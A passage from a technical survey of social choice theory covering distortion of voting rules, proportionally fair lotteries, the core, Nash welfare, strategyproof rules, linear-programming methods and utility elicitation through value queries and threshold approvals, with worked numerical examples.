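The minority's option gets more than a fifth of the probability because the ballots don't show which camp has the stronger preference. Suppose the organiser picks a random voter's favourite, and that the 80 like both options equally while the 20 like only b. Switching to b for certain would leave the utility of the 80 unchanged and multiply that of the 20 by five, so the average factor is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. In the opposite case, the 80 like only a and the 20 are indifferent. Switching to a for certain would multiply the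 utility of the 80 by 1.25, and the average is 1.2. Shifting probability from a to b lowers the first average and raises the second until both equal 1.4.

Ebadian and colleagues find that, for any split between two options, the best lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the square root of its camp's size. Camps of 80 and 20 differ in size by 4 to 1, so their options' probabilities differ by 2 to 1. The option backed by a minority of 1% has a probability of about 9%. An even split is the hardest case, and the best proportional fairness value there is 1.5.

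"Proportional" is a slightly misleading name when the utilities are hidden. If both camps like only their own option and this is known, the fair lottery is exactly 80/20, with a value of 1. The 2/3 to 1/3 lottery then has a value of 1.2, and the majority has good reason to complain. The majority gives up some of its share to protect the minority in case the majority hardly cares which option wins. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely such indifference is, which the worst-case approach ignores.

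The three-voter election from the start of the report works in the same way. One voter ranks a1, a2, a3, another ranks a2, a1, a3, and the third ranks a1, a3, a2. The lottery (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has a worst-case value of 19/9, or about 2.11. Everybody prefers a1 to a3, so moving all of a3's probability to a1 can only help. That leaves a choice between a1, which two voters prefer, and a2, which one prefers. The square-root formula gives them probabilities in the ratio √2 to 1, so the best lottery is about (0.586, 0.414, 0), with a worst-case value of 1.47.

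### Why the price of hidden utilities is only logarithmic

With more alternatives, drawing a random voter's favourite can serve every voter badly. Suppose 99 voters each have a different favourite and all rank the same alternative, c, second. The draw never selects c, so each voter has only a 1/99 chance of getting one of their top two alternatives. If every voter values c as much as their favourite and gets no value from the other alternatives, switching to c would make everyone 99 times better off. Giving c half of the probability and dividing the rest evenly among the favourites brings the worst-case value below 4.

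Ebadian and colleagues prove that for any set of rankings, some lottery has a worst-case value of at most 2(1 + ln 2m). This bound is 12.6 for 100 alternatives and 17.2 for 1,000. Their rule picks the lottery with the lowest worst-case value for the given ballots.

The proof, like the existence proof for stable lotteries, uses a game in which a designer chooses a lottery x and an opponent names an alternative a. The opponent's score, which the designer wants to keep low, is the average over voters of 1/x(alternatives the voter ranks at least as high as a). Since 1/h is a convex function of h, averaging two lotteries gives a score no higher than the average of their two scores, so the designer gains nothing by randomising between lotteries. By the minimax theorem, it is then enough to find a good reply for the designer when the opponent first commits to a probability distribution z over alternatives.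 Ebadian and colleagues call this reversed version the dual game.

The designer replies with a lottery that is half a copy of z and half an even lottery over all m alternatives. Consider one voter, and let T_j be the probability that this lottery gives to the voter's top j alternatives, with T_0 = 0. The opponent names the voter's j-th choice with probability at most 2(T_j − T_{j−1}), because the designer's lottery contains half of z. The opponent then scores 1/T_j from this voter. The expected score is therefore at most

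2 × the sum over j of (T_j − T_{j−1})/T_j

The first term in the sum is 1. Each later term equals 1 − T_{j−1}/T_j, which is at most ln T_j − ln T_{j−1}, because 1 − y never exceeds −ln y. When these bounds are added, all the logarithms cancel except the first and last, so the sum is at most 1 + ln T_m − ln T_1. T_m is 1, and the even half of the lottery makes T_1 at least 1/(2m). So the expected score from each voter, and hence the average, is at most 2(1 + ln 2m).

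The even split between copying and spreading keeps the algebra simple but isn't the best choice. If the designer copies z with weight 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1, the same argument gives 8.8 instead of 12.6 for 100 alternatives.

Ebadian and colleagues show that no rule can avoid the logarithm, using elections like the following one with eight voters and 15 alternatives. Each voter has a different first choice. Pairs of voters share a second choice, groups of four share a third, and all eight share a fourth.

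If the voters like only their first choices, an even lottery over those eight alternatives gives each voter a utility of 1/8. If they like their top two equally, an even lottery over the four second choices gives each voter 1/4. The corresponding utility is 1/2 if they like their top three equally, and 1 if they like their top four equally. The rule must use one lottery for all four cases. The best such lottery gives a total probability of 40% to the first choices, 20% to the second choices, 20% to the third and 20% to the fourth. Each voter then gets 1/20, 1/10, 1/5 or 2/5 in the four cases, which is always lower by a factor of 2.5 than the utility from the lottery suited to that case.

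Adding another level roughly doubles the number of alternatives and raises this factor by 0.5. With m alternatives, no rule can guarantee a factor below (log₂ m)/2. With 100 alternatives, the best guarantee is between 3.3 and 8.8.

The Stable Lottery Rule, which also protects large groups, is a possible source of this guarantee. Ebadian and colleagues studied a close variant that uses a single, approximately stable committee, and proved a bound of order √m. For 100 alternatives, the constants in their proof give a bound of 340, which is worse than the 100 that an even lottery guarantees.

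### Computing the lottery

The existence proof does not produce the lottery, but the convexity on which it relies makes the search easy. Ebadian and colleagues use projected subgradient descent, which repeats a small correction many times:

1. Start by giving each alternative its share of the first places.
2. Compute the average for every alternative and find the alternative a with the highest one.
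3. Adjust the probabilities in the direction that lowers a's average fastest. This favours alternatives that many voters rank at least as high as a, above all voters whose options down to a have little probability so far.
4. Replace the result with the nearest valid lottery and go back to step 2.

Because the worst-case value is convex in the probabilities, the method cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the best lottery overall. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the best value grows with 1/ε².

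The slope becomes very large near lotteries that almost ignore some voter, which would make the corrections erratic. Ebadian and colleagues avoid this by searching only among lotteries that give each alternative a probability of at least its share of first places divided by 2(1 + ln 2m). The best lottery always satisfies this condition, because if it gave an alternative less, the voters who rank that alternative first would be enough to push the value above the proven bound. In practice, a standard convex-optimisation package solves the problem, and Ebadian and colleagues have published example code.

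### What the core guarantees to a group

Thirty percent of a city's residents have a complaint about its budget if they could take 30% of the money and spend it in a way that makes some of them better off, and none of them worse off, than the whole budget does. A lottery is in the core if no group has a complaint of this kind.

No rule can always satisfy this condition from rankings alone. In the three-voter election, suppose each voter likes only their first choice. The only lottery in the core then gives a1 probability 2/3 and a2 probability 1/3. If a1 had less, the two voters who rank it first could do better by putting their two thirds of the probability on it, and if a2 had less, the other voter could do better by putting their third on a2. But the ballots would be the same if the voter who ranks a2 first were indifferent between all three alternatives, and then this lottery would fail,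 because all three voters together could put all the probability on a1.

The condition therefore has to be relaxed. A lottery is in the α-core if no group has a complaint even after dividing its share of the budget by α. Ebadian and colleagues show that every lottery with proportional fairness α is in the α-core. Suppose a group containing a share s of the voters did have such a complaint. Then some other lottery would multiply every member's utility by at least α/s, and at least one member's by more. The group alone would then bring the average of these factors over all voters above α, which contradicts the original lottery's proportional fairness of α.

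With ten alternatives the bound is 8, so a group of 40% cannot find a way to spend 5% of the budget that is at least as good for all its members as the actual outcome and better for some. This guarantee is modest, and one well-served member is enough to block the whole group's complaint. Proportional fairness itself is stronger on this point, because it implies that, for any alternative, the group's members could gain by an average factor of at most 8/0.4 = 20, however the gains are divided among them.

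No rule can guarantee a core factor below (log₂ m)/8, so logarithmic growth is unavoidable here as well. But this bound exceeds 1, the value for the exact core, only with more than 256 alternatives, so it leaves a lot of room for improvement in smaller elections.

### Nash welfare

The other consequence concerns Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the voters' utilities. It falls to zero if any voter's utility is zero, so maximising it protects everybody to some extent. Rescaling one voter's utilities multiplies the Nash welfare of every lottery by the same factor, so it doesn't change which lottery is best.

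Replacing lottery x with lottery y multiplies the Nash welfare by the geometric mean of the ratios u_i(y)/u_i(x). This is at most their ordinary average, which is at most PF(x). So if a lottery has proportional fairness α, no other lottery has more than α times its Nash welfare. The logarithmic rule therefore has at most logarithmic distortion for Nash welfare, and Ebadian and colleagues' lower bound shows that no rule can achieve a lower order of distortion.

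When the utilities are known, maximising Nash welfare is equivalent to proportional fairness. Maximising Nash welfare means maximising the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. A tiny step from the best lottery x towards any other lottery y changes each voter's logarithm in proportion to (u_i(y) − u_i(x))/u_i(x). Because x is optimal, these changes cannot add up to more than zero. This is the proportional fairness condition from network theory, and it means that PF(x) = 1.

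Cookson and colleagues also describe these as the same lotteries that arise in a Lindahl equilibrium, a concept from economics. It involves an imaginary market in which voters have equal budgets and face personal prices for the alternatives, set so that all voters want to buy the same lottery. A group's influence grows with its size because the budgets are equal.

### Honest ballots cost more here

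Strategyproof rules do much worse than the best rule on this measure. Ebadian and colleagues prove that every strategyproof rule has a worst-case value of at least order √m, while the best rule has order log m. The gap was small for welfare, at least under unit-sum utilities.

The proof uses elections in which every voter ranks the same compromise in position r, while the other alternatives rotate through the remaining positions. If voters like their top r alternatives equally, the rule must choose the compromise with high probability. Barberà's theorem shows that a strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike relies almost entirely on fixed probabilities for the positions. To guarantee a value of α, such a rule must give position r a probability of at least about 1/α − r/m. This must hold for every position, because the probabilities are fixed and the compromise could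 be in any position. The required probabilities add up to about m/(2α²), which cannot exceed 1, so α must be at least about √(m/2).

For 10,000 alternatives, the full calculation shows that any strategyproof rule has a distortion of at least about 69, while the logarithmic rule guarantees at most 21.8. For 100 alternatives, the lower bound for strategyproof rules is only about 5.6, which is below the logarithmic rule's guarantee of 8.8, so the known bounds don't show that requiring strategyproofness increases distortion. The harmonic rule, which is strategyproof, guarantees about 46 for 100 alternatives, so the best possible guarantee for a strategyproof rule lies somewhere between about 5.6 and 46.

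### What fairness costs in average welfare

In the 80/20 election, the fair lottery has a distortion of 1.42 under unit-sum utilities. The lottery with the lowest distortion chooses option a with a probability of about 73% and achieves 1.32, so fairness adds little distortion. Majority rule, which always chooses a, has a higher distortion of 1.5. But if both camps care equally about their own option, majority rule achieves an average utility of 0.8 and the fair lottery only 0.6, a quarter less.

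Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, measured how much total utility is lost by requiring fairness when voters report which projects they approve of. A voter's utility is the share of the budget spent on those projects, so the reports contain everything needed to calculate it. The paper starts with a very weak fairness condition, that each of the n voters gets a utility of at least 1/n.

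Even this condition can greatly reduce total utility. Suppose that 9 of 90 voters approve only of project p, and each of the other 81 approves only of a project of their own. Each of those 81 projects must get at least 1/90 of the budget, which leaves at most a tenth for p. The total utility is then at most 9 × 0.1 + 81/90 = 1.8. Spending everything on p would yield 9, five times as much. In general, the condition can limit total utility to 2/√m of the maximum.

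This doesn't seem like a strong argument against fairness, though. The outcome with five times the welfare gives 81 of the 90 voters nothing, and p wins only because nine people happen to agree.

More surprisingly, much stronger fairness conditions hardly increase the worst-case loss of welfare. Michorzewski and colleagues prove that every outcome in the core achieves at least 1/√m − 1/m of the maximum welfare. The rule that maximises Nash welfare always chooses an outcome in the core and achieves at least 2/√m − 2/m. With 100 projects, these guarantees are 9% and 18%, and the second nearly matches the 20% limit for the weakest condition. The conditions that protect groups also prevent welfare from falling very low, because a large group that agrees on a project must get a good deal of what it wants.

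Typical losses are far smaller. In an example with four voters, the first approves projects a and b, the second a and c, the third a and d, and the last b, c and d. Spending the whole budget on project a maximises welfare but leaves the last voter with nothing. Maximising Nash welfare gives project a 62.5% of the budget and each other project 12.5%. The last voter's utility rises from zero to 0.375, and total welfare is still 88% of the maximum.

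Michorzewski and colleagues also ran simulations with several models of random preferences, and all the rules they tested did better on average than their worst-case guarantees. One rule gives every voter an equal share of the budget and spends that share on the most popular projects the voter approves of. It achieved over 95% of the maximum welfare in many settings, although its outcome is not always in the core. A rule that uses only rankings loses additional welfare because it must also allow for unknown utilities.

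### Does a logarithmic factor protect a small minority?

Suppose 5% of voters share a favourite among 100 alternatives. If the lottery's worst-case value is at most 8.8, the formula implies that this favourite has a probability of at least 0.6%. Its proportional share would be 5%, and choosing an alternative uniformly at random would give it 1%. The logarithmic guarantee is better than uniform random choice only for groups larger than about 8% of the electorate. For smaller groups, the theorem alone guarantees little more than a nonzero probability.

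The lottery often protects groups much better than the theorem guarantees. If the other 95% share another favourite and everybody ranks the remaining 98 alternatives below those two, the square-root formula applies and the minority gets 19%. The guarantee is weaker because it also has to cover elections like the one with compromises at every level, where many possible groups compete for the same probability. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* similarly finds that exact welfare bounds for a few alternatives are much better than the general formulas suggest. Here the general formula gives 4.8 for two alternatives, but the true value is 1.5.

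A larger problem is that a chance of winning may not protect a minority much. A minority that controls 19% of a budget can fund something it wants, but if it has only a 19% chance of getting its way in a single irreversible decision, it will most likely get nothing.

Song and Nguyen (2026) address this problem for committees and lists of projects in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*. They point out that a guarantee that holds only on average, like that of a stable lottery, can leave some voters underrepresented in every committee the lottery might draw. They construct lotteries in which each possible outcome meets a weakened core condition among a subset of the voters. Each voter belongs to that subset with probability at least 63% when the weakening factor is 2, and at least 95% when it is 4.

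They also prove that a single fixed outcome can satisfy the condition for all voters with a factor of 6.24, down from the previous best of 32 for this general setting. In some cases, no fixed outcome achieves a factor below 2. For a committee of ten, a factor of 6.24 still allows 62% of the voters to prefer one outside candidate to the entire committee. With 100 seats, that share falls to about 6%, so the guarantee helps small groups only when there are many seats.

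## Computing the best lottery for given rankings

The bounds in the last two sections cover every possible set of ballots, so a few unusually hard elections determine them. An organiser who has already collected the ballots only needs a good lottery for that one election. The instance-optimal rule picks the lottery with the lowest distortion for the given rankings.

In the three-voter election with rankings a1 > a2 > a3, a2 > a1 > a3, and a1 > a3 > a2, the lottery (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has a distortion of 1.91. Ebadian and colleagues report that the best lottery is about (0.588, 0.412, 0), with a distortion of about 1.54.

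This example is small enough to solve by hand. Everybody prefers a1 to a3, so a3 gets nothing. Let p be the probability of a1. Two sets of utilities then matter:

- The voter who ranks a2 first cares only about a2, and the other two are indifferent between all three alternatives. Then a2 has welfare 5/3 and the lottery has 5/3 − p.
- The two voters who rank a1 first care only about a1, and the other voter is indifferent. Then a1 has welfare 7/3 and the lottery has 2p + 1/3.

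Raising p makes the first ratio worse and the second better. Both equal 17/11, or about 1.545, at p = 10/17. The proportionally fair lottery for these ballots, (0.586, 0.414, 0), is almost the same as the lottery at this p.

On every set of ballots, the instance-optimal rule's distortion is no higher than the Stable Lottery Rule's, so it is also at most 2√m. Boutilier and colleagues showed how to compute the instance-optimal rule in 2015, but did not yet know that its distortion is of order √m. In the election where half of the voters rank a, b, c, d and the other half d, b, c, a, the rule picks a and d with probability 4/9 each and b with probability 1/9. Its distortion is 1.8, compared with 2 for the better of the two stable lotteries considered earlier.

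### Why the worst utilities are so simple

In both of the bad cases above, each voter either cares about a single alternative or is indifferent between all of them. *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, by Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and Shah, proves that under unit-sum utilities, every lottery and every set of rankings has a similar worst case, in which each voter values each of their top r alternatives at 1/r and the rest at 0. The number r can differ from voter to voter. The paper calls these utilities dichotomous.

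The proof starts by getting rid of the fraction in the definition of distortion. A lottery x has distortion at most d if, for every alternative a and all utilities consistent with the ballots,

sum over voters i of [u_i(a) − d × u_i(x)] ≤ 0

For a fixed a and d, the adversary can now deal with each voter separately and make each bracket as large as possible.

Any unit-sum utilities consistent with a ranking are a mixture of m dichotomous patterns. For example, the utilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) are one sixth of (1, 0, 0) plus one third of (1/2, 1/2, 0) plus one half of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The bracket is linear in the voter's utilities, so its value for the mixture is a weighted average of its values for the patterns. This average cannot exceed the largest of those values, so the adversary can do at least as well with a single pattern for each voter.

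### A smaller linear program

A linear program minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve quite large ones. Finding the best lottery is not directly a linear program, because the unknown probabilities multiply the unknown utilities. Boutilier and colleagues avoided this problem by using linear programming duality, but their method needs a separate block of variables and inequalities for each alternative that might be the best. With n voters and m alternatives, the program has on the order of nm² variables and a similar number of inequalities.

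Dichotomous utilities replace the unknown utilities with a short list of known numbers. The only products of unknowns left are d times the probability of each alternative. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and Shah treat each of these products as one variable. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these variables add up to d, so the program minimises their sum. Dividing each variable by the sum gives the lottery.

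This leaves order nm variables but still order nm² inequalities, one for each combination of voter, alternative and pattern. For any alternative on a voter's ballot, some patterns include it in the voter's top r and the others leave it out. Moving one place down the ballot shifts only one pattern from the first group to the second, so the program can carry a running maximum for each group from one place to the next. This reduces the number of inequalities to order nm. For 1,000 voters and 50 alternatives, that is roughly 50,000 inequalities instead of 2.5 million, ignoring constants.

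An organiser may also want to keep an existing voting rule and learn how bad its outcome could be. The paper gives an even faster algorithm for this, which needs no linear program. It runs in O(nm log(nm)) time and also finds utilities that attain the worst case.

To compare the two linear programs, the researchers generated elections with 1,000 voters and 10 to 60 alternatives. The votes came from three models: noisy copies of a common ranking, rankings built from the top by random draws that favour stronger alternatives, and rankings by distance from the voter along a line. With 30 to 50 alternatives, the new program was 5 to 32 times as fast. With 60, the old program did not finish within three hours except in the line model, while the new one took less than 150 seconds. The old program was faster only in the line model with 10 or 20 alternatives.

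The experiments also used 7,742 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, with up to 14,081 voters and up to 1,080 alternatives. The median running time fell from 52 seconds to 0.84 seconds, and 99% of the cases took under 22 seconds. The five hardest took up to an hour and a half. The experiments did not measure the distortion of the resulting lotteries, but they show that computing time is no obstacle for most real elections.

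Ebadian and colleagues note that the program of Boutilier and colleagues works not only for unit-sum utilities but for any class of utilities that linear inequalities can describe, including unit-range utilities. They also note that the best lottery for unit-range utilities is best for approval utilities. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives efficient algorithms for when each voter's utility is a linear function of known features of the alternatives. One algorithm finds the best single winner by computing how much better each alternative could be than every other.

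### Exact values for up to five alternatives

Finding the distortion of a rule, rather than of one lottery, also requires a search over all possible rankings. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* does this for randomised scoring rules, which give points for each position on a ballot and pick an alternative with probability proportional to its points. For these rules, the worst ranking orders alternatives that a voter values equally by putting those with lower total welfare first, so that they collect more points.

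A voter's whole ballot then depends only on which alternatives the voter likes. With five alternatives, this leaves at most 30 types of voter instead of 600. The remaining unknowns are each type's share of the electorate. The resulting quadratic program is not convex, so it is hard to solve in general, but standard software can handle up to five alternatives.

| Rule | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
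|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |
| Best randomised scoring rule | 1.500 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Harmonic points only | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Borda points | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Harmonic rule with uniform half | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| A random voter's favourite | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |

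For five alternatives, the general formula for the harmonic rule gives 7.2, more than twice the true value of 3.17. (The paper calls this the Golden Rule. The points it lists would give the uniform part less weight, but its values for two and three alternatives match the half-and-half version.)

The ranking of the rules changes too. For large m, the harmonic rule needs its uniform half to achieve the best order of distortion among randomised scoring rules, but with five alternatives or fewer, the rule does better without that half. Suppose all voters rank the same one of three alternatives first and place no value on the other two. With the uniform half, the rule picks that alternative only 44% of the time instead of 55%, and this case alone accounts for its distortion of 2.276.

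For three to five alternatives, harmonic points alone are the best choice among the familiar rules, and a purpose-built set of points is slightly better. For five alternatives, the best rule found draws a random ballot and picks its first choice with a probability of about 66%, its second with 21%, its third with 9%, its fourth with 4%, and never its last. An organiser can explain this rule to voters in a sentence or two, which would be hard to do for a linear program.

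Randomised scoring rules are also strategyproof. With five alternatives, no rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.303, so the distortion of the best randomised scoring rule is at most 7% above the best possible. Theorems about how much strategyproofness raises distortion when m is large therefore matter little for a shortlist of five. The same figures imply that the best possible distortion for five alternatives is between 1.03 and 1.11 times √m, which fits the constant of about 1.06 that Ebadian and colleagues wondered about.

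Randomisation still matters a lot when there are few alternatives. With five, the best scoring lottery guarantees at least 40% of the best possible welfare, while the best deterministic scoring rule found guarantees only 9%. The researchers suspect that computing the exact distortion of a scoring rule is NP-hard, which would make the table difficult to extend because no efficient method is likely to exist for large m.

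### How large the loss usually is

Simulations can replace some of these worst-case assumptions with averages. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues ran simulations that kept the worst-case utilities. With 25 alternatives, the best shortlist had five or fewer unless the rankings were almost completely random. Their worst-case analysis would suggest a longer shortlist, of order m^(4/5), which is about 13 for m = 25.

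Boutilier and colleagues also ran experiments with particular utilities. In the first, they drew each voter's utility for each alternative uniformly between 0 and 1 and elected the Borda winner. Over 1,000 random elections of each size, the best alternative's welfare was on average less than 1.01 times the winner's, and never more than 1.1 times, although this ratio is unbounded for Borda in the worst case.

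Their second experiment used Jester, a collection of 4.1 million ratings of jokes. They took the eight most-rated jokes and the 50,699 people who had rated all of them, and treated the ratings as utilities. Across 406 groups of 100 people, electing the joke with the most Borda points or the most harmonic points gave an average ratio below 1.009. Giving one point to each of a voter's top three jokes did slightly worse, with an average of 1.011 and a maximum of about 1.15.

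*Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) also includes simulations on Jester, in which randomised rules had higher average distortion than deterministic ones. Borda did best among the rules that use rankings. According to the paper, randomised rules do worse because people's tastes in these data are fairly similar, so the obvious winner is usually good and a lottery often picks something worse.

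These results are encouraging but partly reflect how the experiments were set up. With uniform utilities and 100 voters, every alternative's average utility is close to 0.5. The best of eight alternatives averages about 0.54, so even an organiser who ignored the ballots would lose only about 8%. In the Jester experiment, Boutilier and colleagues added 10 to the ratings, which had ranged from −10 to 10, to avoid negative utilities. This also brings the ratios closer to 1.

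Other distributions give much worse averages. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) consider voters whose utility for each alternative is independently 1 with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise, so on average only one of the nm utilities in the election is positive. Voters break ties at random when they rank the alternatives. A voter who cares about one alternative ranks it first, but this ballot looks the same as the thousands of random ones. With 100 alternatives and 3,000 voters, the expected welfare of the best alternative is at least 0.63, and no voting rule can achieve expected welfare above 0.04. The ratio is at least 15, and in general it grows in proportion to m, as it does for an organiser who ignores the ballots.

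This example is artificial, since hardly anybody would hold a vote on something that only one person in 3,000 cares about. But it shows that high distortion can also occur in elections that weren't specially arranged to produce it. Average loss depends heavily on how common strong preferences are, which rankings don't show.

*The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* looks for a single rule that performs well across many distributions of utilities. With m alternatives, binomial voting gives the alternative in k-th place on a ballot points equal to the probability that at least k of m fair coin tosses come up heads. With four alternatives, the points are 15/16, 11/16, 5/16 and 1/16. According to Caragiannis and Fehrs, the main result shows that this rule comes close to the lowest achievable expected distortion for any distribution of utilities between 0 and 1. In their example,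 though, even the lowest achievable value is of order m.

An exact distortion value has the same limitation. In the three-voter election, suppose the true utilities are those in column A of the first section's table. Then a1 is the best alternative, and the instance-optimal lottery achieves about 5% less welfare than electing a1 for certain. But under other utilities that fit the same ballots, electing a1 could be 2.5 times worse than electing a2, while the lottery is never more than 1.545 times worse than the best choice. The lottery gives up some welfare in the first case to limit the loss in the second, but the rankings do not show how likely the second case is.

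## Asking voters for more than a ranking

Rankings don't show how strongly voters feel, so an organiser who wants to know has to ask them. Researchers have studied how few extra questions are enough and which kinds are most informative.

### Stating a few utilities

In a value query, the organiser asks a voter for their exact utility for one named alternative. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the organiser already has the rankings and can add a few such queries. Under the paper's simplest rule, the organiser asks each voter about their top λ choices, adds up the answers for each alternative and elects the one with the highest total.

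This guarantees a distortion of at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ. A voter who wasn't asked about alternative x values each of their top λ choices at least as much as x. The welfare from x that the rule didn't count is therefore at most 1/λ of the combined totals of the other m − 1 alternatives, and none of those totals exceeds the winner's. With 100 alternatives, one question per voter guarantees a distortion of at most 100, compared with 10,000 for plurality. Ten questions lower the bound to 10.9, below the Stable Lottery Rule's 20, without needing a lottery or normalised utilities.

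A second rule uses the fact that a ranking is a sorted list. With 100 alternatives, it works like this:

1. Ask for the voter's utility for their favourite. Suppose it is 40.
2. Find the last alternative on the ballot worth at least a tenth of that, which is 4. Ask about the 50th choice. If it is worth less than 4, so is everything below it, so ask about the 25th next, and keep halving the range. Seven questions are enough.
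3. Count the favourite as 40, every other alternative down to the cut-off as 4, and the rest as 0.
4. Add up these simulated utilities over all voters and elect the alternative with the highest total.

In general the cut-off is 1/√m of the voter's utility for their favourite, and the distortion is at most 2√m. The rule makes two kinds of error. It may undercount an alternative above a voter's cut-off by a factor of up to √m. It counts an alternative below the cut-off as zero, but that voter's utility for it is less than 1/√m of their utility for their favourite. The favourites' utilities add up to at most m times the winner's welfare, so this second error is also at most √m times the winner's welfare.

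Using more cut-offs makes the simulated utilities more accurate. With k cut-offs evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each voter answers about k log₂ m questions and the distortion is at most 2m^(1/(k+1)). Setting k to about log₂ m keeps the distortion below 4 for any number of alternatives, and each voter then answers about log² m questions.

With a million alternatives, the search takes at most 381 questions, while asking about the top 381 choices would only guarantee a distortion of about 2,600. The search isn't worth it on a shorter ballot. With 100 alternatives, using six cut-offs takes up to 43 questions and guarantees a distortion of 3.9, while asking about the top 43 choices guarantees a lower distortion of 3.3.

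Ebadian and Shah (2025), in *Every Bit Helps*, found that the best order of distortion with any fixed number λ of questions per voter is m^(1/λ), at least when there are as many voters as alternatives. This is √m for two questions and the cube root of m for three.

Their rule first asks every voter for their utility for their favourite alternative. For the second question, it picks a committee of alternatives so that, for any alternative outside it, the voters who prefer that alternative to every member account for only a small share of the utility reported so far. Each voter then states their utility for their favourite member. Every answer also sets a minimum on that voter's utility for each alternative they rank higher. After the last round, the rule elects the alternative with the highest total of these minimums.

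The constant in this bound is large because a perfectly stable committee may not exist, so the proof allows for a factor of about 32. With 100 alternatives and two questions, the bound on distortion is about 330, while asking about the top two choices guarantees 50.5. The proof's bound is the lower of the two only above roughly 4,400 alternatives. The bound is much lower for assignments, such as giving 100 doctors one office each, because a perfectly stable set of assignments always exists. Two questions per doctor then guarantee a distortion of 20, compared with 100 for one question.

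Nobody yet knows how many questions a voting rule must ask to achieve constant distortion. Ebadian and Shah put the number between order log m, a lower bound from Caragiannis and Fehrs, and order log² m, an upper bound from Amanatidis and colleagues.

### Approving everything above a threshold

In a threshold approval vote, the voter imagines dividing 1,000 points among all the options and marks each one that would get at least, say, 100, without reporting any numbers. In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues compared this ballot with three others for elections in which residents decide how to spend public money. Each project has a cost, and the winning set must fit the budget.

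Another ballot is the knapsack vote, in which each voter selects the best set of projects that the budget can pay for. Its distortion is of order m, the number of projects, which is no better than ignoring the ballots. Suppose there are 100 projects, each costs the whole budget, and each is the favourite of 1% of voters. Each ballot then contains only the voter's favourite. Any lottery over the projects gives some project x a probability of 1% or less. If the supporters of x value only x, and everyone else values only x and their own favourite, both equally, then x has about 50 times the lottery's expected welfare.

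According to Ebadian and colleagues' summary of the results, the distortion is at most of order √m log m for rankings and log² m for threshold approvals. The bound for threshold approvals holds only if the organiser draws the threshold at random. With a fixed threshold, the distortion is at least of order √m, according to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023).

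Random thresholds help because the organiser doesn't know in advance which level of utility matters. The possible utilities can be divided into levels, each twice as high as the one below, and about 2 log₂ m levels cover everything that isn't negligible. If the threshold is at the bottom of a level, the affordable set with the most approvals has at least half the welfare that the best set gets from that level. Choosing the level at random therefore gives, on average, a fraction of order 1/log m of the best set's welfare. The distortion is then of order log m, which is lower than log² m. *Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (2024) also reports a lower distortion than the original study when a voter's utility for a set is the sum of their utilities for its projects.

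With ten projects, log² m and √m log m are almost equal, so experiments are more informative than the formulas for short ballots. Benadè and colleagues used data from elections in Boston in 2015 and 2016 to measure the average ratio between the best possible welfare and the welfare achieved. Threshold approvals did best of the four formats. Rules that minimise distortion for the given ballots also did significantly better than two methods in current use.

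The two elections had 2,600 and 4,430 votes, from which Benadè and colleagues sampled electorates of 5 to 10 voters and ten projects. The real voters had cast knapsack votes or approved up to four projects, so their ballots contained neither utilities nor threshold approvals. The experiment therefore shows how useful threshold approvals would be if voters filled them in correctly, but it didn't test whether voters would do so.

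### Several thresholds and whole committees

*The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) describes a rule in which the organiser sets t fixed thresholds and each voter sorts the candidates into t + 1 levels of value. Each candidate gets the minimum value of the level where a voter placed them, and the committee with the highest total across voters wins. The randomised version uses this rule with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks a committee at random.

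For a single winner and one threshold, the proof resembles the one for the Stable Lottery Rule. Suppose there are 1,000 voters and 100 candidates, the threshold is 0.1, and the best candidate has welfare 500. Voters who don't approve of that candidate contribute less than 100. The remaining 400 must come from at least 400 approvals, because no utility exceeds 1. The candidate with the most approvals therefore has at least 400, each giving a utility of at least 0.1, for a welfare of at least 40. A random candidate has an expected welfare of at least 10. Choosing between these two candidates with equal probability gives an expected welfare of at least 25, a twentieth of 500. One yes-or-no mark per candidate thus gives the same guarantee as the Stable Lottery Rule gets from complete rankings.

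The table shows the upper limits on distortion for 100 candidates and unit-sum utilities.

| Thresholds | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

These limits hold for every committee size, and whether a voter's utility for a committee is the sum of their utilities for its members, their utility for its best member, or one of many measures in between. The randomised rule does better for large committees, since a random committee of 50 out of 100 candidates achieves at least half of the best possible welfare.

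For committees of a fixed size, no rule can improve on the order of these bounds, m^(1/t) for deterministic rules and m^(1/(t+1)) for randomised ones. Ballots don't distinguish between candidates on the same level, so a wide gap between thresholds can hide a large difference in utility. Setting the thresholds too high is worse. If the lowest threshold is 0.02 and there are 100 candidates, every voter may place every candidate below it, and a deterministic rule could then elect a candidate who is worth almost nothing to any voter.

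### How many bits a good decision needs

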